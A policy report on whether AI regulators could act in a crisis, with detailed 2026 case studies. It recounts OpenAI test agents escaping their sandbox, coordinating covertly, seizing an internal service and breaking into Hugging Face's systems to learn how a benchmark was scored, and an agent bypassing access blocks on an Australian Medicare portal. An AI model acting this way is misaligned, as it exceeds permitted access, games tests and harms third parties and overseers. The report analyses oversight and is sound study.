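# Why AI regulators and international bodies may fail in a crisis, and what would make them resilient

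## What a crisis demands of a regulator, and which bodies oversee AI today

Governments began to set up public bodies for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in late 2023. A few of these bodies test new models for dangerous abilities, the European one also enforces a law, and several exist mainly so that countries can share information. This work is called oversight, which means independent checking of those who hold power. In AI, power lies mostly with companies, especially the frontier developers that train the most capable general-purpose models. Governments also hold it once they start using emergency powers.

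Most oversight is slow, and in 2026 events outpaced it. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, took part in security incidents while the companies were testing them, and one OpenAI model hacked an Australian government health statistics website, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. These incidents raised the practical question of whether overseers could do their job in an emergency, with hours to act and the facts in dispute.

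### Crisis, incident and slow harm

Crisis researchers have a fairly settled definition of a crisis. *The Crisis Approach* (Boin, 't Hart and Kuipers, 2017) uses one from the 1980s, in which a crisis is a serious threat to a system's basic structures or values that forces people to make vital decisions under time pressure and great uncertainty. Threats without time pressure don't fit this definition. Its examples of threats that rarely feel like crises are climate change and future pension deficits. A gradual loss of entry-level jobs to AI would be similar, because it could do more total harm than many emergencies, but officials would have years to argue about it. For an AI regulator, then, a crisis is a serious threat that demands an urgent response under uncertainty and that routine procedures cannot handle.

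An AI incident is a much commoner thing: an event in which an AI system causes harm or nearly does. In 2026 an AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks without step-by-step instructions) sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. That is an incident, and detectives can deal with it by checking the tip. Official usage of the word varies. American guidance of October 2026 deals with agents that undermine their operators' controls during training or evaluation, while NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) covers cyberattacks on AI systems as well as misuse and malfunction. (NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency. "SI" is short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI.)

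Whether an event is an incident or a crisis is partly a matter of opinion. Boin and colleagues stress that some politicians and interest groups talk a crisis up to get measures that would otherwise be impossible, while others work just as hard to talk it down. For example, a company that is a week away from a product launch will tend to see an incident rather than a crisis.

Institutional resilience is a body's ability to keep doing its work in a crisis while its staff, information, funding or authority is under strain. For example, a well-run office lacks resilience if it stalls when its director resigns.

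### Six tasks, and one invented case

A body facing a crisis has to notice that something is wrong, classify it, decide on a response, act, inform the public, and answer afterwards for what it did. This list of six tasks is the report's own, but it borrows heavily from crisis research, and it is meant to fit a bank run, a reactor accident and a runaway AI agent alike. *Managing Crises* (Boin, 't Hart and colleagues, 2016) sets out five strategic tasks for leaders. The 2017 chapter lists seven: early detection, sense making (working out what is happening), critical decisions, coordination, meaning making (getting others to accept an account of events), accounting for performance, and learning.

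The grid differs from that list in two ways. It makes classifying a separate step because a regulator's powers, money and deadlines often depend on how an event is officially classified, and ordinary rules apply until someone with authority classifies it. It also places learning under answering for one's actions, since learning mostly happens long after the emergency is over.

In a hypothetical case, an American developer is testing an AI agent. On a Friday night, the agent gets hold of payment details, rents servers from a cloud company in another country and copies its parameters onto them, and the copy starts running.

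The developer has the best chance of noticing, provided its logs cover outgoing traffic and somebody reads them at the weekend. The cloud company sees only a new paying customer, and no public body finds out unless someone tells it. The October guidance from three US agencies recommends ten practices, including notifying the government, but all are voluntary, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Speed makes the problem worse. Participants in NIST's workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react, as MeriTalk reported in *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

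Someone then has to identify the event. It could be theft by someone with stolen credentials, a badly configured test, or a loss of control, in which a system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is hard or impossible. The police deal with theft and the company's engineers deal with a botched test, but in most countries nobody is clearly responsible for handling a loss of control. Misidentifying the event can also do harm. Boin and colleagues describe how operators at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant that had an accident in 1979, misread a warning signal, applied the right remedy for a different fault, and kept making things worse until somebody found the real cause. Confusion about who is responsible also delays the response. *Crisis management in government* (Kuipers, 2022) gives the example of the 2004 tsunami, which stranded Swedish tourists in Thailand.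 Policymakers at the Swedish foreign ministry were slow to realise how much of the problem was theirs to handle.

Suppose everyone agrees that the copy is running by itself. Switching off the rented servers would stop it, but might also erase evidence of whether there are other copies. Spending an hour looking for them first would leave this copy running for that hour. The people who best understand this choice work for the developer, which also has to reassure its customers and investors. A minister could overrule them, but would be relying on their evidence to do so.

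Still other organisations have the power to shut the copy down. The developer can stop its own machines and cancel stolen credentials, but it can only ask other companies to act on their servers. The cloud company can cut off a customer in minutes if it believes the developer's report. Police or courts in the host country may be able to order the cloud company to do so, under whatever computer-crime law the country has. The US government cannot simply give orders to a foreign firm abroad, and the European Union could ban the model from its own market, but that would not shut down servers elsewhere. The response therefore depends on several organisations that answer to no common authority. Boin and colleagues think that persuasion alone is usually not enough in such networks and that top-down command can easily backfire.

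Other cloud companies need to know quickly what to look for. The public needs to know whether anything it depends on is in danger. Authorities often cannot give correct information straight away, and a regulator whose only source is the developer will struggle to add to what the developer has already said.

Months after a crisis, legislators in at least two countries will ask why the response took so long. To answer them, a regulator will need the developer's logs and the cloud company's records. If it has no right to demand either, it will have little evidence beyond its own emails.

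### Why standards, audits and fines are a different job

Ordinary regulation shapes what companies do over years. Standards set out good practice in advance, audits check whether firms followed it, and fines make it cheaper to comply than to cheat. At each stage the regulator gathers evidence, hears the company's side, gives reasons and prepares to defend them in court. These steps are slow because they are meant to prevent arbitrary decisions and help officials avoid mistakes. In the invented case, none of them would help before Monday. The threat of a fine may make a company more careful next year, but it has no effect on a copy that is already running.

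Boin and colleagues argue that most public organisations were built for routine business and value fairness, lawfulness and efficiency, whereas a crisis calls for improvisation, spare capacity and sometimes breaking rules. Darren Jones, a British member of Parliament who worked on AI policy in government, said in a New York Times report that The Indian Express carried in September 2026 that governments think "in time scales of years, not weeks or months".

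Routine regulation is still useful in an emergency, because officials learn from years of audits which engineer to call and what a normal log looks like. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the think tank Chatham House, examines the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attacks of 2017 and COVID-19. It concludes that governance born of a crisis works best when it can use existing institutions, expertise and monitoring. The paper focuses mainly on the rules that follow a crisis, so this finding is only indirect evidence about the first hours. It also recommends that governments give AI institutes formal crisis-response mandates in advance, in addition to their advisory and monitoring roles.

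### The bodies in place in December 2026

The European Union has the strongest legal powers. The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up its AI Office by a decision of 24 January 2024, according to the OECD's register of AI policies. The office supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. EU regulators can demand information, appoint outside experts, order fixes and ultimately block a model across Europe. But the Act generally exempts research and testing before release, which is when the invented agent escaped.

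The office's staff is small for those powers. It has more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Politis, in *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, counted 71 in the two units that handle compliance and the risks of advanced models, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027. That would still leave the two units short of the 160 supervisors of general-purpose models that the think tank Pour Demain wants by 2030, a target that Lawfare cited in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

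The American body's position is uncertain. By October 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It belongs to NIST, inside the Commerce Department. NIST's page on the centre lists voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of their systems, but no power to demand a document or halt a model. Any power to restrict a model lies elsewhere in the federal government, as does some of the testing. An executive order of June 2026 told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. In *CAISI Letter* (2026), Senator Ted Budd described the order to two White House officials and asked them to let the centre keep publishing its research as far as possible.

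By November the centre had stopped publishing and had no permanent head, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The government had hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Two former officials told the AP anonymously that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reporting to the White House might speed up decisions in an emergency, and some people hope it will bring the centre more money. Critics fear that the White House will alter or mute findings that the industry dislikes. In either case, the centre will struggle to inform the public if it does not publish.

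Britain's AI Security Institute is a directorate of the science ministry and describes itself as a research organisation. It tests powerful models before release if the companies agree to give it access. According to Professional Security's *Budget comments*, the October budget added £120 million for the institute and £40 million for a new National Agentic Security Unit, which is meant to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue agents. Responding to incidents is not a stated purpose of the testing institutes.

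China's powers are strongest over services that the public uses. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China and other ministries may inspect a provider, make it explain its training data and algorithms, and order it to suspend a service. The measures do not cover developers that offer nothing to the public in mainland China, so a model that escaped from an internal test would also fall outside them, though general cybersecurity law would still apply.

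No international AI body can issue orders. The network of AI institutes shares testing methods, the UN's scientific panel assesses evidence, and the UN's Global Dialogue gives governments a place to talk. Wilkinson and colleagues note that the UN generally cannot override sovereign states on technology, and they doubt that any existing international institution is well suited to handle a global AI crisis.

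| Body | Legal basis | Staff or budget | Can it compel information? | Can it stop a system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Commission decision of January 2024; AI Act | Over 140 staff, over 40 of them in the safety unit (Agence Europe) | Yes, from providers of general-purpose models | Yes, the Commission can bar a model from the EU market |
| US CAISSI, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Executive action; part of NIST | $10 million a year (Associated Press) | No | No |
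| UK AI Security Institute | Directorate of the science ministry; no statute of its own | About $80 million a year, estimated from the Associated Press comparison with the US; £120 million more announced in October 2026 | No | No |
| Chinese authorities, led by the Cyberspace Administration | Interim Measures of 2023; cybersecurity and data laws | No separate figure for AI | Yes, from providers of public services | Yes, they can order a provider to suspend a service |
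| International network of AI institutes | Joint statements by its members; no treaty | Members supply the staff | No | No |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | General Assembly resolution of August 2025 | 40 experts on the panel | No | No |

### The gap in money and information

The American centre's budget is a small fraction of what its supporters think it needs, though estimates of both amounts differ. House members' *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) gives the budget as $10 million, out of $55 million that Congress set aside for NIST's AI research and measurement. The think tank IFP puts the operating budget at $15 million and says the centre needs at least $84 million a year to carry out its tasks under the government's AI Action Plan. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to write the centre into law, thinks the centre needs close to $100 million, according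 to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a count Tom's Hardware published after the first quarter in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. At that rate, they would spend the American centre's $10 million in about seven minutes. The comparison is crude, because most of the money buys chips and buildings, some of it has little to do with AI, and a regulator can supervise data centres without owning them. But a regulator does need people who can read an agent's logs at any hour, and it has to hire them from the same small pool as the companies.

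Regulators would lack information even if they had more money. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that private companies control most of the relevant data on what AI systems can do and how they fail. Developers have started to use outside evaluators, but they can limit the evaluators' access or stop using them. The problem is worse for AI agents. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to test agents, told the Associated Press that checking only the final result of a task can miss a serious mistake, and that an evaluator has to look at every step the agent took. In an emergency, those steps would be in the developer's logs, and of the bodies in the table, only the European and Chinese ones could demand to see them.

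## The 2026 intrusions by OpenAI agents: Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into an Australian government portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance. In July, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets for developers. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack either target, and OpenAI didn't notice either intrusion while it was happening. Much of the evidence was in OpenAI's logs, where no public authority could see it.

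### A test that ended in another company's systems

In July OpenAI was using a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. It had reduced the safeguards that normally make a model refuse such work. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. The agents left their test environment and, between 11 and 13 July, got into parts of the systems that run Hugging Face's live service.

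*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. Two of the three investigators work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

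Even the agents' motive took weeks to establish. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the agents were trying to get the test's solutions. Five weeks later, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to learn how the test was scored, often because they had received tasks they could not solve honestly.

The damage to customers was small. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's timeline, which lists five customer datasets that the agents opened, all apparently connected with tests of this kind. Hugging Face itself lost more; OpenAI's report mentions four private code repositories and credentials for live systems.

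The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's report and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission | An internal team at OpenAI, in part |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff let the test continue | OpenAI's on-call responders |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal service, repairs it and resumes testing | OpenAI's security staff and the software's maker |
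| 11–13 July | Agents enter Hugging Face, which detects them and locks them out | Hugging Face, which does not know whose agents they are |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes its disclosure and says it has told law enforcement | The public, but still not the source of the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data is affected | Neither company knows that OpenAI is responsible |
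| 19 July | An alert reveals agents at work inside OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI's security staff |
| 20 July | The two companies compare stolen credentials and find that they match | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly accepts that its models did it | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its report, and METR and Redwood publish theirs | The public |

Sources differ on how long the intrusion lasted, mostly because they count from different starting points. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, told Reuters that it ran from 11 to 13 July (*OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say*, 2026). Hugging Face's later technical timeline is consistent with those dates, putting the time inside the company's infrastructure at roughly two and a half days. The actions recorded in the timeline span about four and a half days, starting early on 9 July, because they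 include preparations on other companies' systems. The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, counted about four days, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions*. The Alliance's account describes a quiet day followed by a final burst of activity, whereas Wijk and colleagues found that the agents' messages peaked on 11 July.

Reuters' sources also date the first contact between the companies to on or around 20 July, while OpenAI's report gives 17 July. Both dates could be right if Reuters' sources did not count a routine question from a customer. An OpenAI spokeswoman told Reuters that its story contained several inaccuracies but did not respond when asked what they were.

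### Warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs, as Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The clearest came on 27 June, when responders correctly traced an alert to agents that were taking the ExploitGym test and leaving each other messages on an internal service. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. Eight days later, after the service had collapsed under the agents' activity, responders discovered that agents had administrator control over it. The responders took the service offline, blocked the routes they knew about and let testing resume on 7 July, but agents were back on the public internet the next day.

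OpenAI therefore noticed the problem early but misclassified it. It repaired a damaged service, when the larger problem was a group of agents that kept getting round its controls. The responders on 27 June had seen the agents' messages, but according to OpenAI's report, the leaders in charge of incident response were still unaware of them in early July. Reuters' sources said that OpenAI runs many tests at once and that employees sometimes struggle to keep up with the data, which may partly explain why the leaders didn't know.

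OpenAI learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face while it was investigating an attack on its own research systems. A monitoring tool flagged the agents attacking those systems on Sunday 19 July, and staff began to stop the tests about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including keys and login credentials. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them during its own response to the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI realised that the two investigations concerned the same event.

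Stopping the models took longer than identifying them. OpenAI blocked the test on 20 July, stopped all use of the research model on 25 July, and found and shut down one more version from the same family on 29 July. If a government had ordered a complete halt on 20 July, it would have depended on OpenAI to find everything still running, which took the company nine days.

On 20 July, OpenAI also shut down the computing service it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Some work resumed under tighter security, but reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models intended for release stayed paused for two weeks. More restrictions followed in August. OpenAI chose the length of the pause and the conditions for ending it.

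OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Wijk and colleagues did not check this claim because their review did not cover the company's planned remedies.

### The responders and their suppliers

Hugging Face's staff had a log of more than 17,000 events and needed to know quickly what the intruder had touched. They first sent the material to leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then used their own machines to run GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model (its developer publishes the parameters, so anyone can run it). By the company's account, they finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

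Hugging Face did not say how much time it lost to the refusals. They clearly did no lasting harm, but Hugging Face is an AI company with suitable hardware and staff who know which open-weight model to pick. A hospital or a small ministry would have had neither.

Providers write the rules for their commercial models with ordinary use in mind. These rules may be sensible, since the commands they block would also help a real attacker, but in an emergency someone at the provider has to waive them. The provider may also be involved in the incident. On 16 July, Hugging Face did not know which company's model had attacked it. If a commercial model's filters had let the logs through, Hugging Face might have given its evidence to the company it was investigating. It avoided this by running a model on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials from spreading further.

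OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access through its Trusted Access programme, which allows vetted defenders wider use of its models for security work. That would help in a future attack, but a regulator that wants to use a commercial model to read agents' logs needs permission before an incident. Hugging Face advises defenders to vet a capable model and have it ready on their own infrastructure.

The episode quickly became part of a wider policy dispute. The chip maker Nvidia cited it when launching an alliance to promote open models for security. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, replied that open access might help attackers at least as much as defenders in some cases, and that testing before release should settle the matter. Hugging Face said that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on commercial models. The evidence supports only the conclusion that responders need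 some capable model that will work for them in an emergency. An open-weight model met that need in July, but access to a commercial model, agreed in advance, might also have met it.

### Eighty-four days in Australia

The Australian intrusion was smaller and happened earlier, but OpenAI found it later. On 18 June, an agent was researching public spending on medicines when the Medicare statistics portal blocked its access to some information. The agent bypassed the block, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. It read non-public files and wrote others to an internal server, Asianet Newsable reported in *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*. OpenAI said the agent had seen aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said officials did not believe it had accessed any personal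 information, according to SBS News's *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent enters the portal | Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government |
| August | OpenAI finds the access during a wider review of its agents | OpenAI |
| 10 September | OpenAI notifies the Australian government | Australian officials |
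| 15 September | Services Australia, which runs the portal, reports the matter to the Australian Signals Directorate's cybersecurity centre | The government's technical specialists |
| 24 September | Albanese makes the intrusion public | The public |
| 6 October | Parliamentary hearing | Members of parliament |

The government learned of the intrusion 84 days after it happened. OpenAI itself did not know about it for at least the first six weeks. The company discovered it in August and took between 10 and 40 days to tell the government, depending on the date of discovery. Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the delay and had told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of Australia's "extreme concern", according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

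The Australian government added its own delays to OpenAI's. Its systems had failed to detect the intrusion, and Albanese said the investigation would examine why. Officials then took five days to pass the news from Services Australia to the government's cyber specialists, and the public heard nine days later. Information Age reported in *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that emails and texts revealed delays and worries in Canberra.

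Prime Minister Albanese called the event "obviously unacceptable", while his deputy, Richard Marles, stressed that its impact was relatively minor. Both descriptions fit, because the portal held no sensitive records but an AI agent had entered a government system despite explicit refusals, apparently for the first time. By the definitions used here, it was an incident and not a crisis, since nobody had an urgent decision to make by the time anyone knew about it. The same 84 days would have mattered a lot if the agent had copied patient files or disrupted payments.

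The dates also show that an authority can learn little from a developer's early assurances. On 28 July, OpenAI said that its review so far had found no other activity as severe or large as the attack on Hugging Face, only a small number of cases in which models had used exposed credentials on other services. The statement may have been honest, but the agent had entered the Medicare portal almost six weeks earlier and OpenAI had not yet found out.

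### What the authorities knew and could have ordered

In the Hugging Face case, the victim made the earliest known report to an authority. Hugging Face had told law enforcement by 16 July, and one of Reuters' sources said the company had called the FBI before OpenAI got in touch. The FBI declined to comment, and Reuters could not establish whether it had opened an investigation. OpenAI's account of its initial response lists lawyers, the security firm CrowdStrike, METR, Redwood and the affected companies. It mentions no regulator and gives no date on which OpenAI told a public authority.

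It is unclear whether any law required OpenAI to report either intrusion to an authority sooner. Data-breach laws usually cover personal information and place the reporting duty on the organisation that held it, so they are poorly suited to a developer whose agent took statistics from somebody else's server. The voluntary American guidance on notifying the government appeared only in October, after both intrusions. The section on the European Union covers rules that set a fixed deadline for reporting serious AI incidents.

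Regulators also had little power to order a halt. The American AI centre has no such power, and the EU's powers generally begin when a model is released, which was never the plan for this research model. Criminal investigators had a clearer role, though mostly after the event. Schneier, a security expert, asked why the US was not prosecuting OpenAI under its main computer-crime law. A reader of his blog replied that prosecutors would struggle to prove intent and that the company's conduct looked more like recklessness. The Cloud Security Alliance considers the law on autonomous systems unsettled and warns that organisations that oversee their agents poorly could be liable for negligence.

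Stronger powers would not have solved the immediate problem, because nobody knew whom to send an order to while the agents were inside Hugging Face or for a week afterwards. An authority could have acted earlier only if it had already known about the takeover of OpenAI's internal service in early July or the alert of 27 June.

Not knowing an attack's source is also dangerous in itself. Schneier thought the same attack would have caused an international crisis if a Chinese company's model had carried it out. Between 16 and 20 July, officials who read Hugging Face's disclosure could not rule out a Chinese model, because Hugging Face had described an autonomous agent and said that the model behind it was unknown.

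### The reports and the official inquiries

The reports of 26 August are unusually detailed, but OpenAI controlled much of what outsiders could examine. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at the company between late July and mid-August. They received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files. They took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models. When they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back and supplied more. This access allowed them to correct the company's early account of the motive.

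OpenAI also set the dates the review would cover. Fortune reported in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) that the reviewers were to look only at 7 to 13 July. The reviewers' own report gives a somewhat wider period, starting on 26 June, although they concentrated on the later week. Both periods end on 13 July, before OpenAI discovered anything, and the review also excluded the company's investigation. The independent report therefore cannot explain why OpenAI took a week to recognise its own agents. The only public explanations come from OpenAI and Reuters' anonymous sources.

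OpenAI could also remove any information that was not already public. The reviewers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from redactions they point out. METR depends on good relations with developers, and the reviewers knew that a report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They say this concern influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their findings. A public investigator with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

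METR has since called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the most serious incidents, with access to the models and their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR had already recorded 44 cases of misbehaviour by large developers' agents, including escaping from tests, inventing results and going against what users wanted. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wanted the law to require such investigations once an incident passes a set severity, modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes.

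Fifteen American state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August to ask for more details. On 24 August, five weeks after OpenAI's admission and two days before its report, Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, issued a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information, as Otto (2026) reported for the news site CyberScoop. Inquiries also began in the US Senate, at the Federal Trade Commission (the American consumer-protection and competition agency) and in the Australian parliament. The Australian government set up a taskforce to review whether its procedures suit incidents that involve AI, and the Signals Directorate began a forensic investigation. These actions help to hold OpenAI and the Australian government to account, but they could not have helped to contain either intrusion.

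### Skill or luck

The argument for leaving containment to the companies is based on Hugging Face's performance. Its staff and its own AI tools found the intruding agents and removed them after about two and a half days, before OpenAI knew anything was wrong. A regulator probably could not have acted faster, and an official who insisted on approving each step might have slowed the work. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion to the public three days after it locked the agents out. OpenAI accepted responsibility one day after it linked the intrusion to its agents, and the two companies then investigated together.

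But the attack had already weakened considerably by the time Hugging Face shut it out. More than a day earlier, at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment. All eleven agents that an automated analysis had identified as the main coordinators were gone by early that day. Wijk and colleagues could not establish why, but they think an outside process probably ended the runs unexpectedly. They do not know whether the agents would otherwise have achieved their goal. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major and possibly final warning shot.

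The sudden stop did not end the attack. The remaining agents were still copying Hugging Face's source code on 13 July, and the company's staff cut them off. The staff's skill ended the intrusion, but luck had more to do with how little harm it caused, because the agents were trying to get a better test score rather than to sell or destroy data. It was also lucky that Hugging Face was one of the few organisations with its own AI-based detection and the means to run a large model. OpenAI found out only because other agents had set off an alarm in its own systems.

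The Medicare portal intrusion is stronger evidence than the Hugging Face one against the view that companies can manage without regulators. The portal was outdated, and nobody contained the intrusion. The agent entered and left without its operator or its victim noticing.

A public authority could probably have helped most by connecting the two companies' information. By mid-July, OpenAI knew that agents had taken over one of its internal services, and Hugging Face was collecting evidence that included the name of an OpenAI server. An office that had received both reports might have matched them some days before the companies did so by accident. It would have needed the legal right to receive the reports and staff who could compare them over a weekend. Even after OpenAI notified the Australian government in writing in September, the government took five days to pass the notice to its own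 cyber specialists.

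## The European Union's AI Office: reporting deadlines and powers to intervene

The European Union's AI Office comes closest to being a body that could have matched the two companies' reports with each other. Companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to it, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to investigate and fine them. *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, in The Indian Express, quotes officials as saying that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during tests, both told the Commission about their incidents before going public. The Commission can have had only about a day's notice of the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI went public the day after it recognised the agents as its own.

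### What the Commission can order

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them, so in May 2026 it still depended on the companies' goodwill. CNA's *EU says OpenAI offers to open access to cybersecurity model* reported that OpenAI had offered access to its cybersecurity model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic had not yet reached the subject of access. For models on the market before August 2025, enforcement starts only in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

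The Commission usually starts by requesting information. Its letter has to state the legal basis and purpose of the request, set a deadline and warn of fines for false or incomplete answers, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. The Commission chooses the deadline, and the company can ask for more time. A company that ignores the request gets another one and then risks a fine for not replying, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

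If the answers are not good enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts, after consulting a board of national representatives. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out the procedure. The Commission can demand access to the model's parameters, its source code, the servers that run it and anything else the company's own employees can reach, and it again sets the deadline. An open call for experts would take time, but the Commission can appoint members of its scientific panel directly.

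The EU's access to AI models can also depend on the US government. According to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* in The New Indian Express, the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos model because of US export-control orders, and an EU official admitted anonymously that this could happen again.

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can ask a company to comply with the law, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found, or restrict, withdraw or recall its model. It may hold talks first and make the company's promises binding. None of these steps has a fixed timetable. Although the law calls these measures requests, a company that refuses one can be fined.

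Fines are the slowest tool. *Article 101* of the AI Act caps them at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The company can also ask to see the case file, and arguments over confidential documents can add weeks. Once fined, the company can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

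In urgent cases, the Commission can also order interim measures before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The procedural regulation sets no waiting period, so in principle the Commission could act within a day or two. But even when there is danger, it needs initial evidence that the company has broken the Act. The only measure the regulation names is keeping a model off the market, which would not stop an escaped copy, but the wording leaves room for other orders, such as stopping a test. A company might challenge an interim order in court, partly because the Commission wrote this power into its own procedural rules and Article 93 does not mention it.

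### Do the powers reach a test that goes wrong?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's intrusions both began in tests. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google disclosed a similar one in September, in which a Gemini model got into three companies' systems after a test began. The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not tests in real-world conditions.

Four members of the European Parliament, among them Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, argue that this exemption leaves Europeans unprotected. The Commission disagrees, and its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it can enforce the Act from the testing phase onwards if a provider loses control of a model and this affects the EU's internal market. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that experts quoted in the German press doubt the Act covers the summer's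 intrusions at all.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) takes a position between the two, arguing that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face intrusion but that a future developer might not have to report a similar one. The case for a duty to report in July is stronger because GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling, took part in the attack. If only the unreleased research model had been involved, OpenAI would have had a better argument for the exemption. In an emergency, a company could raise this argument against an urgent order, and the Commission would have to answer it while the agent was still running.

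### What the Commission did after the summer

The Commission started with the mildest of its new powers. On 24 August the AI Office sent out letters headed "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. (Mondaq dates the letters 29 August, but Euractiv had reported them three days before that.)

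The safety questions went to developers of some of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how these developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Separate questions on copyright and training data went to more than 30 companies.

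In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the intrusions. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), which summarised the Euronews report without independently verifying it. Virkkunen did not name the companies, but she said the questions covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

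By early December the Commission had apparently not announced any finding of infringement, urgent measure or fine. Investigations often take longer than four months, and both companies' intrusions ended before the Commission's powers took effect. Nobody has yet seen how fast it would act while an agent was still out of control.

### The reporting deadlines

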